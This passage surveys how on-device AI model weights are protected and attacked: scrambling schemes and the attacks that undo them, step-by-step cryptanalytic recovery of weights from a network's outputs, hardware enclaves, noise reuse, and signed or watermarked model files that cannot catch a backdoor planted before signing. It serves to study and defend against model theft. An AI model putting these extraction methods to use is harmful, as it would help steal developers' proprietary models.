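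Against ArrowCloak, the matching attack produced copies only 1.10 times as accurate as those made from the model's answers alone. The model also ran 2.83 times as fast with ArrowCloak as it did entirely inside the protected area.

A year later, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) broke the repair in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*. Everything ArrowCloak adds to a layer points in the same direction, so an attacker who analyses all the layer's scrambled weights together can find that direction, remove it, and match what remains against the public model. Across six models, this recovered 99.92% to 100% of the order without querying the protected model. Three rebuilt classifiers agreed with the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs. For one of these models, the attack took less than 12 seconds.

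Adding more secret directions improved the protection. With 512 of them, a rebuilt classifier agreed with the original only 48% of the time, about what guessing would achieve on a task with two possible answers. But the protected area then had to do roughly as much arithmetic as if it had run those layers itself.

ArrowCloak's designers also made a cryptographic argument for it. They wrote the attacker's task in the form of learning with errors, a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. Liu and colleagues reply that this proves nothing about ArrowCloak, because easy tasks can take the same form as hard ones. Factoring 15, for example, is a factoring problem that a child can solve. The designers would have had to show that anyone able to break ArrowCloak could also solve learning with errors.

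Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, looked for a weakness that such schemes share. They show that seven published schemes, including ArrowCloak, combine just four operations: reordering, rescaling, changing a few scattered weights, and adding a pattern built from a few directions. They then attacked a general scheme that includes every efficient combination of the four. Some systems regularly change their secret to stop attackers from gradually learning it. The attack exploits this by comparing at least four differently scrambled copies of the same weights.

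Zhou and colleagues note that adding a completely random number to every weight would be secure, but that subtracting the effect afterwards would take as much computation as the original calculation. They propose two further operations that mix the weights more thoroughly. These reduced the stolen copies' average accuracy to about that of copies made from the model's answers alone. However, they tested this defence only against their existing attack, not one adapted to it, and do not claim it is secure in general. ArrowCloak had passed a similar test before Liu and colleagues designed an attack for it.

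In TEESlice, the repair by Zhang and colleagues, the developer leaves a public model unchanged on the graphics chip and uses the private data to train only small additional parts, which stay in the protected area. No private weights need scrambling, and nothing learned from the private data is exposed. In tests on image classifiers, stolen copies were only 1.23 times as accurate as those made from answers alone, and the method needed about a tenth as much protected computation as earlier ones. A safety constraint trained into the private parts would also be out of an attacker's reach, but the attacker could still run the public model without it.

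### Recovering weights from answers

Even if the weights never leave a company's servers, an attacker may be able to work them out from the network's outputs. The best-known method works on networks of ReLU neurons. When a small change in the input moves a neuron's total across zero, the neuron switches on or off, and the slope of the network's output changes abruptly.

Suppose the output rises by 4 for each unit added to the first input and by 7 for each unit added to the second. Just past a switching point, these slopes are 19 and 12. The differences, 15 and 5, come from the neuron that switched, because the other neurons contribute the same amount to the slopes on both sides. Its two weights are therefore in the ratio 3 to 1. Their absolute size doesn't matter, since the weights in the next layer can be scaled to compensate. After recovering one layer, the attacker can calculate its outputs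 and move on to the next.

These measurements do not show which side of the switching point the neuron is active on. An earlier attack would have had to try up to 2^256 combinations for a layer of 256 neurons. In 2024, Adi Shamir and others published a method that avoids this search. *Model Extraction from Neural Networks* (Schneier, 2024) reproduces their summary, which describes a test on an image classifier with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million weights. The step that replaces the search took 30 minutes on a 256-core computer. Schneier calls the result interesting but much more theoretical than practical.

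Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, introduced the first defence designed against this kind of attack. They add a penalty to the training loss for differences between the weights of neurons in the same layer:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × sum of squared differences

If two neurons are nearly identical, they should switch at nearly the same point, so the attacker would measure their combined effect and could not separate them. Kurian and Aysu tested networks with 6,280 to 100,480 weights. Attacks that took 14 minutes to four hours on ordinary networks had not succeeded on the protected ones after 48 hours. The defence changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. However, they acknowledge that it "does not improve the theoretical security".

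In November 2026, Wu, Liu and colleagues showed in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* that the defence had actually worked because the attack's software sorted its measurements badly. The similar neurons still switched separately when the input changed in small enough steps. But the software assumed that two measurements came from the same neuron if about ten of their 784 weights matched, which happened constantly once the neurons were similar. Wu and colleagues compared all the weights instead, which raised recovery of the protected first layer from 0% to 100% in all six networks they tested.

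Companies could also round the network's answers to hide small changes in slope. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier study in which attackers got around this by changing the input in larger steps. Other attacks need only the network's final decision, not its scores.

All these networks are tiny by current standards. Llama 3 70B has nearly 60,000 times as many weights as the 2024 classifier, and language models also have components that a network of plain ReLU neurons lacks. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (December 2026), Zheng, Chen and Dong came closer to a language model by recovering a working equivalent of one complete Transformer block with up to about 1.05 million weights. Language models stack many such blocks. Even in the number format where recovery was least accurate, the copy's outputs differed from the original's by less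 than 1%.

The block was artificial, and the attackers had much better access to it than a chatbot's users normally get. They could feed it any list of numbers, within a size limit, and see the full list of numbers it produced for the last token. A chatbot's users normally send text, which passes through dozens of blocks, and get text back. Scaling up the attack would therefore not be enough to extract a commercial chatbot's weights through its ordinary interface.

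### When the attacker knows the method

Encryption also hides weights, and it satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle, since an attacker who knows the method and has the encrypted file still needs the key. Shuffling and rescaling have a secret key too, but a key makes a method secure only if an attacker can't feasibly work it out from everything they can see.

Scrambled weights have trouble meeting this condition because the graphics chip must calculate with them and the protected area must correct the results with little computation. Scrambling that meets both requirements tends to preserve patterns that an attacker can compare with a public model. Well-encrypted weights show no such patterns, but a graphics chip can't run them directly. Special forms of encryption allow calculation on encrypted data, but *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes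 them as often too slow for language models that have to respond quickly. Obfuscation that cryptographers can prove secure is also far too inefficient.

For now, a device usually has to decrypt a model before running it, so the weights are safe only if the decrypted copy stays inside protected hardware. *SLIM*, by Wang, Guan and colleagues, says that existing ways of sharing the work with an unprotected chip are either slow or insecure.

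Another approach is to protect more of the hardware. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that protects a language model with TrustZone, the protected area in many phone processors. Keeping the weights there takes up scarce memory, while loading them only when needed slows the model down, which is one of the problems the paper addresses. Security Boulevard (2026) describes ASGARD, which extends the protected area to the chip that speeds up a network's calculations, with almost no loss of speed. Some of Nvidia's server chips already have their own protected areas, but most devices lack such chips.

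Attackers can also sometimes infer secrets from protected hardware through side channels, such as a chip's timing or power use, and the main studies of scrambling leave such attacks out. Developers can also misuse a sound method. Systems that share work with a graphics chip often hide the data they send it by adding random noise, which is secure if they use fresh noise every time. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* shows that reusing noise prepared in advance can expose the secrets and defeat the check that the chip calculated correctly.

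### Signed model files

A company that wants to stop people from tampering with a model can, instead of hiding the weights, sign the file with the same kind of digital signature that the loan-approval backdoor relies on. The company signs a checksum of the file, and the device checks the signature before loading the model. If anyone has changed even one bit of one weight, the check fails.

An attacker who replaces a file can also replace an unsigned checksum stored beside it, but not a signed one. The check treats the file as a string of bits, so it works equally well whether the weights are public or secret, and whether or not anyone can interpret them.

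A signature shows that a file has not changed since the developer signed it, but not that the file was clean when it was signed. If poisoned training data or a dishonest contractor had already given the model a backdoor, the developer would sign the compromised model and every device would accept it. Someone who steals the signing key can also make devices accept a tampered model.

The check also applies only to the file, so it misses Rowhammer attacks on the running copy. It works only if the device performs it, and someone who downloads a model onto their own computer can skip the check and run a modified copy.

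*AttestLLM* (2025) describes a way to check which model a device is running. The developer trains a hidden mark into the model's internal activity, and the device's protected area checks for this mark while the model runs. In tests on models from the Llama, Qwen and Phi families, the method resisted attempts to substitute another model or forge the mark. Like a signature, the mark shows where a model came from, so the developer still needs other evidence that the original was safe.
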